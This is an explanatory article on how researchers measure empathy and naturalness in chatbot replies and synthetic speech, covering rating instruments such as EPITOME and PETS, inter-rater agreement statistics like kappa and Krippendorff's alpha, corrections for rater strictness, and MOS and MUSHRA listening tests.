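# Measuring empathy and expressive naturalness in AI dialogue with rating scales, Elo rankings and human judges

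## What empathy and naturalness mean in AI dialogue, and how agreement between judges is measured

Developers of chatbots and voice assistants want to know whether their systems respond well to people's feelings and talk the way people do. No instrument measures either quality directly, so researchers ask judges, who may be ordinary people, specialists or other language models, and turn their answers into averages, win rates and rankings. People already use chatbots for companionship, customer service and health care, so it matters what those figures measure.

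If a woman tells a chatbot that her father's cancer has spread and that she has to phone her brother tonight, it might reply, "I'm so sorry. That is devastating news, and it makes sense to feel overwhelmed. Please be gentle with yourself." Or it might reply, "Oh no. I'm sorry. Do you know what you're going to say to him?" If readers were asked which reply is kinder, many would probably pick the first. If they were asked which sounds like a person, they might pick the second, because the first sounds like a sympathy card. If the woman were asked which she wanted, she might say neither, because she came for help with the phone call. A published score for "empathy" or "naturalness" depends on which of these questions the researchers asked, and whom they asked.

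### Empathy

The psychologist Edward Titchener brought the word "empathy" into English in 1909 as a translation of the German *Einfühlung*, and scholars have disagreed about its meaning ever since. Many accounts treat empathy as a trait, the capacity to share another person's feelings (affective empathy) or to work out what they are without sharing them (cognitive empathy). Someone with little feeling for others can still learn to sound caring, so a person's speech may not reflect the trait.

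Ratings of a language model's replies can't settle whether it has empathy as a trait, because that is a question about its inner workings. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) deliberately exclude the trait because they say applying it to language models leads to "a paradox of semantics". They instead study empathic communication, which they define as words or tone that acknowledge and respond to another person's feelings, whatever the speaker feels. By this definition, a tired nurse who finds the right words has communicated empathically, and a chatbot can do so too.

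Perceived empathy is how understood, validated or cared for a reply makes someone feel, or seems likely to make them feel. The difference shows in the questions that judges answer. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, one question is whether the response attempts to explore the other person's experiences and feelings. A judge can answer that by looking for a question in the text, and the second reply to the woman contains one. Another is how far reading the response would make the person feel understood, which a judge can answer only by imagining being the woman.

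Most evaluations of AI dialogue measure either the empathy expressed in the words or the empathy a person perceives, because neither a transcript nor a person's report of how the words made her feel gives access to empathy as a trait. Perceived empathy is harder for an outside observer to measure. In *SENSE-7* (2025), people rated their own extended conversations with AI systems and explained their ratings. Their explanations included expectations that did not appear in the conversation, which made the ratings hard to predict from the transcript.

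### Naturalness

Naturalness is how closely a reply, a voice or the flow of a conversation resembles a human speaker's. In text chat, judges assess it from the wording alone. The sympathy-card reply is grammatical and kind, but it reads like something few people would text to a friend.

In spoken systems, naturalness also applies to the voice, and researchers have had a lot of trouble defining it. In *How Should We Define Voice Naturalness*, Shirali-Shahreza (2023) ran a standard listening test, in which listeners aren't told what "natural" means, and found that their definitions differed and sometimes contradicted each other. In *What is Naturalness?*, Pandey, Le Maguer and Harte (2025) distinguish two meanings of the word. One is human-likeness, and the other is appropriateness, or how well a voice suits its use. A robot in a children's game, for example, can have an appropriate voice without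 sounding human.

Researchers generally measure human-likeness against recordings of people. *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation* (Bailly, André and colleagues, 2025), an overview by 22 speech researchers, calls this a category error. A recording is fixed, whereas a live speaker adapts to the listener's reactions. A synthetic voice could match recordings perfectly and still not adapt. How human a voice sounds also depends partly on the meaning and structure of what it says, according to *Human or machine?*, a research summary from the Max Planck Society.

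*From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026) breaks timing into four skills. A system should stay silent when the user pauses before finishing, give short listener signals such as "mm-hm" (backchannels) without taking over, answer promptly once the user has finished, and follow the user's new direction after an interruption.

People notice timing by itself. In *TurnNat*, Zhang, Thebaud and colleagues (2026) altered the turn-taking in 20- to 25-second clips of real two-person conversations. They delayed a reply by 1.2 to 2 seconds, moved a reply forward so that it overlapped the other speaker, or removed or inserted a turn. Three native English speakers judged each of 150 pairs of original and altered clips, and they chose the original as more natural in 70% of judgements. The delayed replies test timing most cleanly, because the words and voices stay the same and listeners heard no more editing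 glitches in the altered clips than in the originals. For these pairs, listeners chose the original 75.6% of the time. The early replies are weaker evidence because listeners heard more glitches in those clips, and the difference in glitch ratings (0.67 of a point on a five-point scale) was about as large as the difference in naturalness (0.70).

A system with a good voice can also be poor at conversation. *DiffuPlex* (2026) reports tests of full-duplex models, which listen and speak at the same time. Listeners rated the voice and the dialogue separately, each from 1 to 5. The earlier model Moshi scored 3.52 for voice and 2.86 for dialogue, while one version of the new system scored 3.54 for voice but 4.07 for dialogue. Speed probably accounts for part of the gap. In the interruption test, Moshi responded to 76.5% of interruptions, after 1.23 seconds on average, while the new system responded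 to 99.5%, after 0.35 seconds. Moshi's answers also fitted the user's request less well, according to a language model that scored them, so the dialogue rating reflects both timing and wording.

Expressiveness is how well a voice conveys the intended emotion, emphasis and attitude. It differs from naturalness, since a voice can have a human timbre and still say "I'm so sorry" in a flat tone. Listeners do not always separate the two, and may describe poor expression as unnaturalness. In *The Human Takes It All*, a study of reactions to synthetic voices, one participant complained of unnatural rhythm and intonation, "like someone reading something that they don't really understand".

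Researchers can separate empathy from naturalness, at least in principle, by choosing what to ask raters. In *Exploring Prosodic Features Modelling for Secondary Emotions Needed for Empathetic Speech Synthesis*, a project on voices for healthcare robots, 29 people rated how close emotional synthetic speech came to a human voice. Enthusiastic speech scored lowest, but the ratings don't measure whether it sounded enthusiastic.

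### Who judges, and in what format

The woman with the sick father is the participant, so her score is a first-person rating. She alone knows what she wanted, but she can compare only the replies she received, and she may score them generously out of politeness.

All other judges give third-party ratings after reading or hearing the conversation. Experts have training in communication or a related field, and are scarce and expensive. Crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through online platforms, are plentiful, and researchers include checks to catch the inattentive ones. In the *DiffuPlex* tests, for example, listeners had to give a silent recording the lowest score. Such checks don't catch people who listen carefully but understand the question differently from its author. Language-model judges are language models that researchers prompt to score or compare other systems' replies. They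 are fast and cheap, but their answers can change from one run to the next.

These judges can read the same line differently. In one conversation from the study by Kumar and colleagues, a supporter answered someone's trouble with a remark that began "Yea, we all wish things were different". Experts marked it as dismissing the person's emotions, because it treated a private difficulty as something everybody has. One crowd worker agreed, but another thought it validated the emotions, a third that it encouraged the person to say more, and a fourth that it showed understanding. Bailly and colleagues expect participants and outside observers of spoken interaction to give complementary judgements, which is a reason to collect both.

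Judges usually either rate items or compare them. On a rating scale, a fixed set of ordered answers such as 1 to 5, they score each item by itself. In a pairwise comparison, they choose the better of two items. A rating gives some idea of how good a reply is, but judges may score the same reply differently, and two replies can get the same score even if everyone would prefer the same one. Comparisons reveal small differences but don't show whether either reply was good. Researchers can combine many comparisons into a ranking, for instance with Elo ratings.

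The choice of format can change the conclusion. Bailly and colleagues note that in the most recent Blizzard Challenge, a long-running test of speech synthesis systems, listeners who scored isolated sentences could not tell the best synthetic speech from human recordings. Closer comparisons of the same sentences still exposed weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues used both formats on the same clips and found an average advantage of 0.68 of a point for the unaltered clip, in addition to their 70% preference.

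### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgements of the same thing agree. Validity is how well a score measures what its users take it to measure. Low reliability limits validity, because a score that changes with the judge cannot closely track the quality being rated. Reliable scores can still be invalid, because judges may share a habit unrelated to that quality.

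Listeners can rate real human speech as less natural when it has a foreign accent. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026) played samples of spoken English to 320 listeners, half of them native speakers of English and half of Japanese. Some samples were recordings of real American or Japanese speakers, with the background noise cleaned up. To check that listeners were paying attention, the researchers kept only those who gave low marks to two deliberately monotone samples. When asked simply how natural the speech sounded, native English speakers gave the recordings of Americans 4.28 out of 5 and those of Japanese speakers 2.75.

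Other listeners rated how human-like the speech sounded. Native English speakers gave the Americans 3.95 and the Japanese speakers 2.89, a gap of 1.06 points instead of 1.53. Japanese listeners, who had presumably heard far more Japanese-accented English, gave 4.00 and 3.65. Both groups still rated the Americans higher when asked how natural the speech sounded *as non-native speech*. The pattern is consistent, and accent explains part of it. Raters in the *DiffuPlex* study were told not to mark down a voice for its accent, which is sensible, but the findings of Onda and colleagues make it doubtful that an instruction can remove the effect completely.

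Empathy has a similar problem, though it is less obvious which side is wrong. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, experts answered one set of questions about how a reply would make the person feel and the support it offered. They agreed with each other fairly well, averaging 0.60 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The people who had received the replies also rated them on six of those questions. On those six, the experts' agreement with the recipients was only 0.11, compared with 0.33 for crowd workers. The experts may be reliably measuring something other than perceived empathy. Kumar and colleagues offer another explanation, that recipients and crowd workers both inflate their scores to be nice, which makes their ratings more alike. The agreement figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

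### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious way to measure reliability is to count how often two judges give the same answer. The trouble is that they will sometimes match by luck, and if one answer is very common they will match by luck most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is how far the judges' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

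Take two raters who each read 100 chatbot replies and decide whether each is empathic. Each says yes to 90, and they give the same answer on 84. Only one table fits those totals:

| | Rater B: empathic | Rater B: not empathic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: empathic | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Rater A: not empathic | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If the raters answered at random but each still said yes 90% of the time, they would both say yes in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of cases and both say no in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11.

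The two raters in the table agree on 84% of replies, which looks respectable, but their kappa is only 0.11. Kappa is low because rater B rejected only two of the ten replies that rater A rejected, when chance alone would have produced one. These raters would be almost no help in finding a chatbot's cold replies.

Statisticians have long argued about this, and some treat the low value as a defect of kappa. If each rater had said yes to 50 replies and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.68. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes the general pattern, the "kappa paradox", in which high observed agreement goes with a low or even negative kappa because chance agreement is also high. The score also depends on how chance is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* sets out several definitions, including one in which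 each rater tosses a fair coin. Under that definition, the lopsided table also scores 0.68. Another index, AC1, gives it about 0.80. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the paradox can arise because one category is very common or because a rater tends to favour it, and kappa alone does not show which. Either is plausible with polite modern chatbots. The safest practice is to publish the raw agreement and the split between categories alongside kappa.

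Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, which makes little sense on a five-point scale. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more. The common quadratic version squares the distance between ratings, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. Kumar and colleagues use this version, and found a median of 0.58 between experts across 21 questions. That is "moderate" by textbook labels, but the labels are fairly arbitrary, and they instead use the experts' own agreement as the benchmark for other judges. Agreement varied a lot by question: it was high for whether a reply explored the person's feelings (a median of 0.76), where a judge can look for a question mark, and low for whether it communicated understanding (0.29).

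Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges, with missing ratings, and with categorical or numerical ratings, so it suits crowd studies, where different people rate different items. The experts' alphas in the same study ranged from 0.29 to 0.78.

The intraclass correlation treats ratings as quantities. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies, rather than from the raters' habits and noise. It can describe one rater or the average of several. If a single rater's intraclass correlation is 0.30, the average of ten such raters reaches 0.81, so the figure is hard to interpret when a paper doesn't specify which one it reports. Averaging cancels only the errors that differ from rater to rater, though. When Kumar and colleagues averaged their crowd workers'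 ratings, the averages still agreed with the experts less well than the experts agreed with each other.

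## Scoring empathy on rating scales

Psychologists have measured empathy with questionnaires since the 1960s, and several of the instruments researchers now apply to chatbots are based on those questionnaires. The psychologists' argument for rating scales is that each score can be interpreted on its own. Suppose raters judge how far a chatbot's replies dismiss people's emotions, from 1 for "not at all" to 5 for "very much". An average of 1.2 is good regardless of how other chatbots score, and a hospital could decide in advance to reject any system that averages above 2. Pairwise comparisons can't support a rule like that, because the preferred reply may still be dismissive.

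A scale with several questions also shows which part of a reply fails. In *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers rate chatbots' replies to people describing emotional experiences. One model, trained only on Reddit conversations, scored 3.89 out of 5 for fluency but 2.31 for empathy and 2.21 for relevance to what the person had said. After further training on conversations about feelings, it scored 3.25 for empathy and 3.33 for relevance.

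A single question is much less useful for identifying what a reply lacks. In *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025), thirty people rated replies to nine difficult situations from "not at all compassionate" to "very compassionate". ChatGPT and Claude each averaged 4.1 and healthcare professionals averaged 2.6, but the ratings alone can't show what the professionals left out.

Some developers have used conversation length or the number of active users, instead of rating scales, as a sign of empathy. Concannon and Tomalin (2023), in *Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems*, object that these measures are unrelated to any accepted definition of empathy. They want a standard questionnaire so that results from different laboratories can be compared.

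### The main instruments

Empathetic Dialogues is a dataset of about 25,000 short conversations, and the name also refers to the three rating questions used with it. Rashkin and colleagues hired 810 US crowd workers to write the conversations. In each one, a worker described a situation in which they had felt a particular emotion, such as pride or fear, and another replied without seeing the emotion's label. To evaluate a chatbot, raters read its replies in such conversations and score them from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"), with 3 meaning "somewhat". They rate empathy (whether the replies showed an understanding of how the person felt), relevance (whether the replies seemed appropriate and on topic) and fluency (whether the language was understandable and accurate).

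Many later papers kept the three labels but changed the questions. In *EmpHi* (2022), "empathy" is whether the listener can imagine being in the speaker's situation. In *CheerBots* (2021), it is whether the response sounds sympathetic, and in *Emily* (2021), it includes whether the system goes on to elicit positive emotions. The scale points also differ, with a 3 meaning "somewhat" for Rashkin and colleagues but "neutral" in *CheerBots*. So a 4.0 for empathy in one of these papers isn't comparable with a 4.0 in another, and readers can interpret either score only if the paper prints the question and the meaning of each scale point.

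EPITOME is more specific. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, designed it for online forums where volunteers answer people in distress. With clinical psychologists, they adapted older scales for face-to-face therapy into three questions, each with a score of 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). Their examples all answer the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack":

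| Question | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions: does the reply express warmth, compassion or concern? | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations: does it communicate an understanding of the person's feelings and experiences? | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations: does it try to find out about feelings the person hasn't mentioned? | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

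A reply that contains only advice or facts scores 0 on all three scales. Sharma and colleagues trained eight crowd workers by phone and had them score 10,143 replies. About 44% contained at least a weak emotional reaction, but only 24% contained any exploration, so the volunteers should ask more questions.

The nine Perceived Empathy items come from an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) on whether AI can make people feel heard. As Kumar and colleagues describe it, 501 people recorded an account of a complex personal situation and received a written reply from another person or from Bing Chat. Outside raters then scored the replies on a seven-point scale. Six items measure how far the reply would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. The other three cover emotional support, practical support and the responder's effort in writing, which raters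 can only guess at.

Kumar and colleagues also introduced Lend an Ear, based on counselling methods and research on listening and how doctors talk to patients. It has six five-point questions. Three cover merits: validating the partner's emotions, encouraging them to elaborate, and paraphrasing to show understanding. The other three cover faults: giving unsolicited advice, shifting the focus to oneself, and dismissing the partner's emotions. Because a 5 is the worst score on a fault question, anyone who wants a single total must first reverse those scores. The conversations are role plays in which a person comforts a language model. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), a study on the same platform, the model's troubles included losing a job and a relative's cancer.

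Two instruments are specifically for machines. Concannon and Tomalin's Empathy Scale for Human–Computer Communication has ten items, which observers score from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extensively") after reading a whole conversation. Nine are adapted from the observer-rated Therapist Empathy Scale. Concannon and Tomalin removed its references to tone of voice and gesture and kept qualities such as warmth, concern, acceptance of the person's feelings and responsiveness, which means following the person's lead. The tenth item is "fallacy avoidance", meaning that the system doesn't make "blatantly implausible" claims about its own personal experience. They don't assume that a 7 on every item is ideal, and they say that the scale still needs a validation study.

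Users themselves rate a system's empathy on the *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)*, developed by Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024). They rate ten statements with a slider from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 100 ("strongly agree"). Six are about emotional responsiveness: whether the system considered the user's mental state, seemed emotionally intelligent, expressed emotions, sympathized, showed interest and helped the user cope. Four are about understanding and trust: whether the system understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, and whether the user trusted it.

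### How researchers build and test a scale

Writing ten plausible statements is easy compared with testing whether people's answers to them are consistent with one another and reflect the intended quality. PETS is a good example of this testing because Schmidmaier and colleagues documented every step.

The researchers began by interviewing 18 specialists, mostly in human–computer interaction and psychology, and reduced the transcripts to 100 statements. Eight other experts rated how relevant each statement was to empathy, and the team dropped the 55 that fewer than five experts considered relevant. This cut-off was lenient, since the guideline they cite would have required seven of the eight experts, and only 13 statements met it. A focus group then removed nine more statements and added two reworded ones, which left 38.

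Next, 324 people each read or listened to one of 18 stories about using a machine and rated the machine on all 38 statements. The stories came in pairs, such as one in which a robot comforts a nervous patient in a doctor's waiting room and another in which a digital kiosk collects the patient's details.

The team then ran an exploratory factor analysis on the answers. If people who agree that a system "sympathized with me" also tend to agree that it "showed interest in me", both answers may reflect one underlying impression, called a factor. The analysis estimates how many factors would account for the correlations among the answers, and how closely each statement follows each factor (its loading, which is near 1 for a very close match). After discarding statements with lopsided or near-duplicate answers, the team analysed 26 and found two factors. They kept the 12 statements with loadings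 of at least 0.75.

Exploratory analysis produces some structure from almost any data, so the team then tested the structure on new people. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers fix in advance which statement belongs to which factor, then measure how far the correlations this predicts are from the observed ones. A common index of this gap, the root mean square error of approximation, should be below about 0.08. With 200 new participants and four new video stories, it was 0.084. Removing two statements lowered it to 0.052. Dropping statements until the fit improves can tailor a scale to one sample, so the team tested the ten-statement version on another 100 people, and the index was 0.034.

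The total is simply the average of the ten ratings, which Schmidmaier and colleagues write as

PETS = 0.6 × emotional responsiveness + 0.4 × understanding and trust

where each part is the average of its own statements. If a user gives the six emotional statements 80, 70, 60, 70, 80 and 60, their average is 70. If the other four get 90, 80, 40 and 90, their average is 75. The total is 42 + 30 = 72. The 40 is the rating for trust, which the total hides.

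The reliability figures look excellent. Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when answers to the different statements rise and fall together, was 0.96. When 51 of the participants rated the videos again twelve weeks later, the intraclass correlation between their two sets of ratings was 0.94 for the total and 0.80 for understanding and trust.

However, these figures probably make the scale look better than it is. Two of the four videos showed machines designed to be warm, which averaged 75.5 and 60.6, and the other two showed plain software, which averaged 33.0 and 16.3. With differences that large, almost any questions about warmth would separate the machines, and the answers would correlate. A developer choosing between two polite chatbots needs a scale that detects much smaller differences, and the study doesn't test whether this one does.

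Schmidmaier and colleagues also checked validity by having 96 people fill in other questionnaires alongside PETS. Its two parts correlated only 0.10 and 0.13 with a measure of usability, so people weren't just rating how easy the machine was to use. As the team had expected, the correlations with measures of feeling understood and emotionally connected were higher, at 0.39 to 0.53. The correlations with human-likeness were about 0.35 and 0.33, but another test could not rule out values as high as 0.86, above the 0.75 cut-off for calling two measures distinct. High PETS scores may therefore partly reflect how human a machine seems. Nobody in these studies had used the machines, which the team acknowledges as a limitation.

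### One reply, two verdicts

A validated scale can still contradict another, even when every rater follows the instructions. Suppose someone types "I am about to have an anxiety attack", and a chatbot answers, "I also have anxiety attacks at times which makes me really terrified." The sentence is one of Sharma and colleagues' own examples of a strong interpretation, because describing a similar experience communicates understanding. Here is how a rater might score it on EPITOME and on three items of Concannon and Tomalin's scale:

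| Item | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EPITOME: emotional reactions (0–2) | 0 | The fear is about the chatbot's own attacks |
| EPITOME: interpretations (0–2) | 2 | It describes a similar experience |
| EPITOME: explorations (0–2) | 0 | It contains no question |
| Human–Computer scale: acknowledging feelings (1–7) | 4 | It names terror, but not as the person's feeling |
| Human–Computer scale: responsiveness (1–7) | 2 | It turns the conversation towards the chatbot |
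| Human–Computer scale: fallacy avoidance (1–7) | 1 | Chatbots don't have anxiety attacks |

The reply gets full marks for interpretation and the lowest possible mark for fallacy avoidance. Sharma and colleagues wrote their definition for human volunteers, who may well have anxiety attacks, so the two scores conflict only when a machine sends the same words. PETS is closer to EPITOME here, since one of its ten statements is that the system expressed emotions, and the warm machines in its test stories used phrases such as "I know how it feels to…" and "I'm getting angry too".

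The instruments also score advice differently. If the woman whose father has cancer has to phone her brother and the chatbot only suggests an opening sentence for the call, the reply scores 0 on every EPITOME question. It would score well on the practical support item of Perceived Empathy. On Lend an Ear, the suggestion counts as a fault unless she asked for it. A developer who used EPITOME scores alone to improve the chatbot could end up discouraging the help she came for.

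### Correcting for strict and generous raters

On a 5-point scale, some people rarely give a 5 and others almost always do, but studies don't always check for this. *E-CORE* (2023) had three annotators rate replies from 1 to 5, and presents an average rank correlation of 0.64 between them as evidence of reliability. Rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, so it is a perfect 1 even if one annotator gives three replies 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5.

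Strictness does little harm to a comparison if every rater scores every chatbot equally often. In many crowd studies, though, people rate whatever the platform shows them. Imagine that Ana is generous, Ben is strict, and each of them rates ten replies:

| | Ana's average | Ben's average | Average of all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 4.0 (8 replies) | 2.0 (2 replies) | 3.6 |
| Chatbot Y | 4.5 (2 replies) | 2.5 (8 replies) | 2.9 |

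Ana and Ben both prefer Y by half a point, but X comes out 0.7 ahead overall, because Ana rated most of its replies.

The simplest remedy is to standardise by rater. Researchers subtract each rater's own average from their scores and usually divide by the rater's standard deviation, so that someone who uses the whole scale doesn't count for more than someone who stays between 3 and 4:

standardised score = (score − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

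In the example, Ana's average is 4.1 and Ben's is 2.4. Subtracting each rater's average from their scores puts Y ahead by 0.32, which is the right order but too small a gap. Ana's average is lower than it would otherwise be, partly because she mostly saw the weaker chatbot, and standardising treats that as strictness. Standardising also removes the scale's main advantage, its labelled points. A hospital can set a limit at "slightly dismissive" much more easily than at 0.3 standard deviations above a rater's average.

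A mixed-effects model avoids both problems by estimating everything at once:

score = overall average + chatbot effect + rater effect + conversation effect + error

Because the rater effect accounts for Ana's generosity, the chatbot effect depends mainly on how the same person scored X and Y. With enough ratings, the estimate would be close to the half-point difference that Ana and Ben agree on, measured on the original scale. The model is "mixed" because it treats the chatbots as the specific systems being compared (fixed effects) and the raters and conversations as samples from larger populations (random effects). The estimate for a rater who scored only two replies is therefore pulled towards the average, so that those two scores don't have too much influence. The model also gives more realistic margins of error, since a thousand ratings from ten people contain less information than a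 thousand ratings from a thousand people.

Neither method helps when raters understand the question differently. Adjusting for how generous each rater is won't resolve the disagreement between the crowd workers who took "we all wish things were different" as validation and the one who took it as dismissal. Clearer definitions and training might help. Kumar and colleagues gave the Lend an Ear crowd workers examples for each question, and Sharma and colleagues gave theirs feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. Trained crowd workers still disagree with experts, so training only partly solves the problem.

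### Crowded tops, overlapping questions and unequal steps

Even after correcting for raters' habits, scores can bunch at the top of the scale. Kumar and colleagues found that crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 questions. People who received the Perceived Empathy replies mostly chose 5, 6 or 7 out of 7. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, the best chatbot scored 4.65 for fluency and human replies scored 4.68, which left little room to measure further progress in fluency.

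Bunched ratings can be accurate, since most replies from a polite chatbot are polite. In that case, the scale needs harder questions, such as ones about faults, because a warm reply can still contain unwanted advice. *Towards a Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Empathetic Conversational Systems* (2024) proposes rating each reply instead of the whole dialogue, and includes a question on whether the reply shows a lack of interest or concern. Negative questions also expose raters who agree with everything. PETS has none, because all the negatively worded statements were dropped during its development, and Schmidmaier and colleagues accept that this may raise scores.

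Overlap between items is a problem for anyone who wants a diagnosis. Kumar and colleagues measured it with the variance inflation factor, which depends on how well the scores on one item can be predicted from the scores on the others:

variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − share of variation predicted)

An item's variance inflation factor is 10 if the other items predict 90% of the variation in its scores. In the experts' ratings, the factor was above 10 for all three Empathetic Dialogues questions and for eight of the nine Perceived Empathy items. If a chatbot scores slightly higher on "accepted" than on "affirmed", the difference is therefore mostly noise. Overlap helps if researchers only want one overall score, because averaging several imperfect measurements of the same impression gives a better one. This is why PETS kept statements that correlated strongly with their underlying factor.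 But the overlap that makes a questionnaire consistent also makes it worse at distinguishing nine separate qualities.

The last objection is that the points on a scale are ordered categories, and averaging them assumes that the steps between them are equal. Nobody has shown that the move from "not at all" to "slightly" is as big as the move from "quite a bit" to "very much". In *E-CORE*, raters chose 4 for fluency when hesitating between 3 and 5, so a 4 there reflects indecision as much as quality. In Sharma and colleagues' data, 71% of replies contained no interpretation (scored 0), 3% a weak one (1) and 26% a strong one (2). The average is 0.56, about halfway between "absent" and "weak", although almost none of the replies were weak.

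Researchers can avoid the assumption with an ordinal model. It treats the rater's impression as a continuous quantity that a series of cut-points divides into categories:

probability of a score of k or lower = F(cut-point k − quality of the reply)

F is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The model estimates the cut-points from the data, so the steps between scale points can be unequal, and it can also include rater effects. With many ratings, it will usually rank chatbots in the same order as plain averages do, which is a fair argument for using averages. Averages are more misleading when a chatbot is erratic. A chatbot that always earns a 3 has the same average as one that earns a 1 half the time and a 5 the other half, but the second gives someone in distress a one in two chance of a terrible reply. Publishing the share of replies at each scale point would show this difference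 without any model.

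## Scoring the naturalness and expressiveness of synthetic speech

Speech researchers mostly use the mean opinion score, or MOS. They play short recordings to listeners, who rate each one from 1 to 5, and average the ratings. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms standards, set out the method in Recommendation P.800 (1996) as a way to judge how well a phone connection carries speech, with the labels bad, poor, fair, good and excellent. Researchers who build synthetic voices kept the labels but usually ask about naturalness instead, which is vaguer. Most people recognise a crackling line, but Shirali-Shahreza found that they have conflicting ideas of what "natural" means.

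### How a listening test works

Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025), in *TTSDS2*, compared 20 text-to-speech systems released between 2022 and 2024, all of which can imitate a voice from a short sample. They used recordings of real people in four kinds of speech: clean audiobook readings, noisier audiobook readings, YouTube clips, and children talking to a virtual tutor. For each kind, they chose 60 speakers and took two recordings of each. Every system got the first recording as a sample of the voice and the transcript of the second as the text to read. All the systems therefore imitated the same speakers saying the same words as in the real recordings, so a listener's fondness for one speaker couldn't favour one system.

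They then hired 200 native English speakers from Britain and the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. They asked the listeners to wear headphones in a quiet room and excluded anyone who failed an attention check. Each listener heard only one of the four kinds of speech. In the MOS part, listeners rated the naturalness of 30 clips, five to a page, including one real recording per page. In two other parts, they compared synthetic clips with real ones, once for naturalness and once for how alike the speakers sounded. The order of the three parts varied between listeners so that tiredness didn't always affect the same one. The whole test took about half an hour and produced 11,846 ratings.

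Some researchers also check whether a listener rates the same clip consistently. In *PashtoTTS-Bench*, Rahman (2026) plans to do this by playing some clips twice in a test of synthetic voices in Pashto, a language of Afghanistan and Pakistan. Rahman also decides in advance that the paper must report the scores as unreliable if Krippendorff's alpha among the listeners is below 0.5.

The last step is averaging, and the precision of the average depends on the number of ratings. In the TTSDS2 study, 200 people each rated 24 synthetic clips from 20 systems, so each system got about 240 ratings. If those ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the 95% margin of error is

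1.96 × 1 / √240 ≈ 0.13

Most of the margins of error that Minixhofer and colleagues report are close to this. The top three systems scored 3.41, 3.36 and 3.33, which is too close for the test to separate them. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many ratings.

Ratings are ordered categories, so a difference between average ratings also needs a statistical test suited to ordered data. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025), a guide for reviewers, recommends tests that use only the order of the ratings, such as the Mann–Whitney test.

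### Direct comparisons and hidden references

In a comparison mean opinion score (CMOS) test, listeners hear two recordings and score one against the other, from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better). If synthetic speech averages 0 against real speech, listeners had no overall preference. Unlike a simple vote, CMOS records how strong the preference is.

MUSHRA, another telecoms standard, was designed for testing compressed audio. Listeners hear several versions of the same recording side by side and score each from 0 to 100. One version, called the hidden reference, is an unlabelled copy of the original. It should score near the top, so researchers can exclude listeners who mark it down. Others, called anchors, are copies that the researchers have damaged by a known amount, usually by cutting out the high frequencies. Anchors fix the lower part of the scale, so that a score of 40 means roughly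 the same thing in different tests.

MUSHRA doesn't transfer well to synthetic speech. Its standard anchor is a recording of a person with the high frequencies cut, which sounds muffled but keeps its human rhythm and intonation, so it isn't a standard example of unnatural speech. Cooper and colleagues say that no true MUSHRA test exists for text-to-speech, because text-to-speech has no anchors. They call the existing versions "MUSHRA-like" and treat their scores as relative. The reference is also a problem, since there are many good ways to say a sentence and the synthetic version may differ from the recording.

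### Why scores from different tests don't compare

Listeners rate real speech below the maximum score of 5. In the TTSDS2 study, real speech averaged 3.70 and the best system 3.41, though some of the real recordings were noisy and others were of children, which probably lowered the average. In the study by Onda and colleagues, native English listeners gave real American speakers 4.28. In *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (Takagi, Kawamura and colleagues, 2026), 15 native Japanese listeners rated 656 clips. They gave undamaged recordings of four professional speakers 3.49 and undamaged synthetic speech, in four other voices, 4.00.

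The Japanese system's 4.00 can't be compared with the 3.70 for real English speech, because the two scores come from different listeners, languages and recordings. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the system outperforms human speakers. Even the 3.49 and 4.00 from the same test aren't cleanly comparable, because the speakers differed.

Similar problems affect published claims that a system has matched human speech. Minixhofer and colleagues found that, in the developers' own tests, three of the 20 systems had scored within 0.05 of real speech and another four had beaten it. In the shared test, the smallest gap on MOS was 0.29. The developers had chosen their own sentences, listeners and competitors, and any of these can raise or lower a score, so the difference need not mean that they cheated.

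A voice's score depends on the other voices in the test, because listeners tend to use the whole scale for whatever they hear. A mediocre voice may earn a 4 among robotic voices and a 2 among excellent ones. Cooper and colleagues therefore advise researchers to include rival systems in their own tests and never to copy a rival's MOS from its paper. Including real speech helps too, but subtracting its score from a system's doesn't make two studies comparable, because the difference also depends on the recordings.

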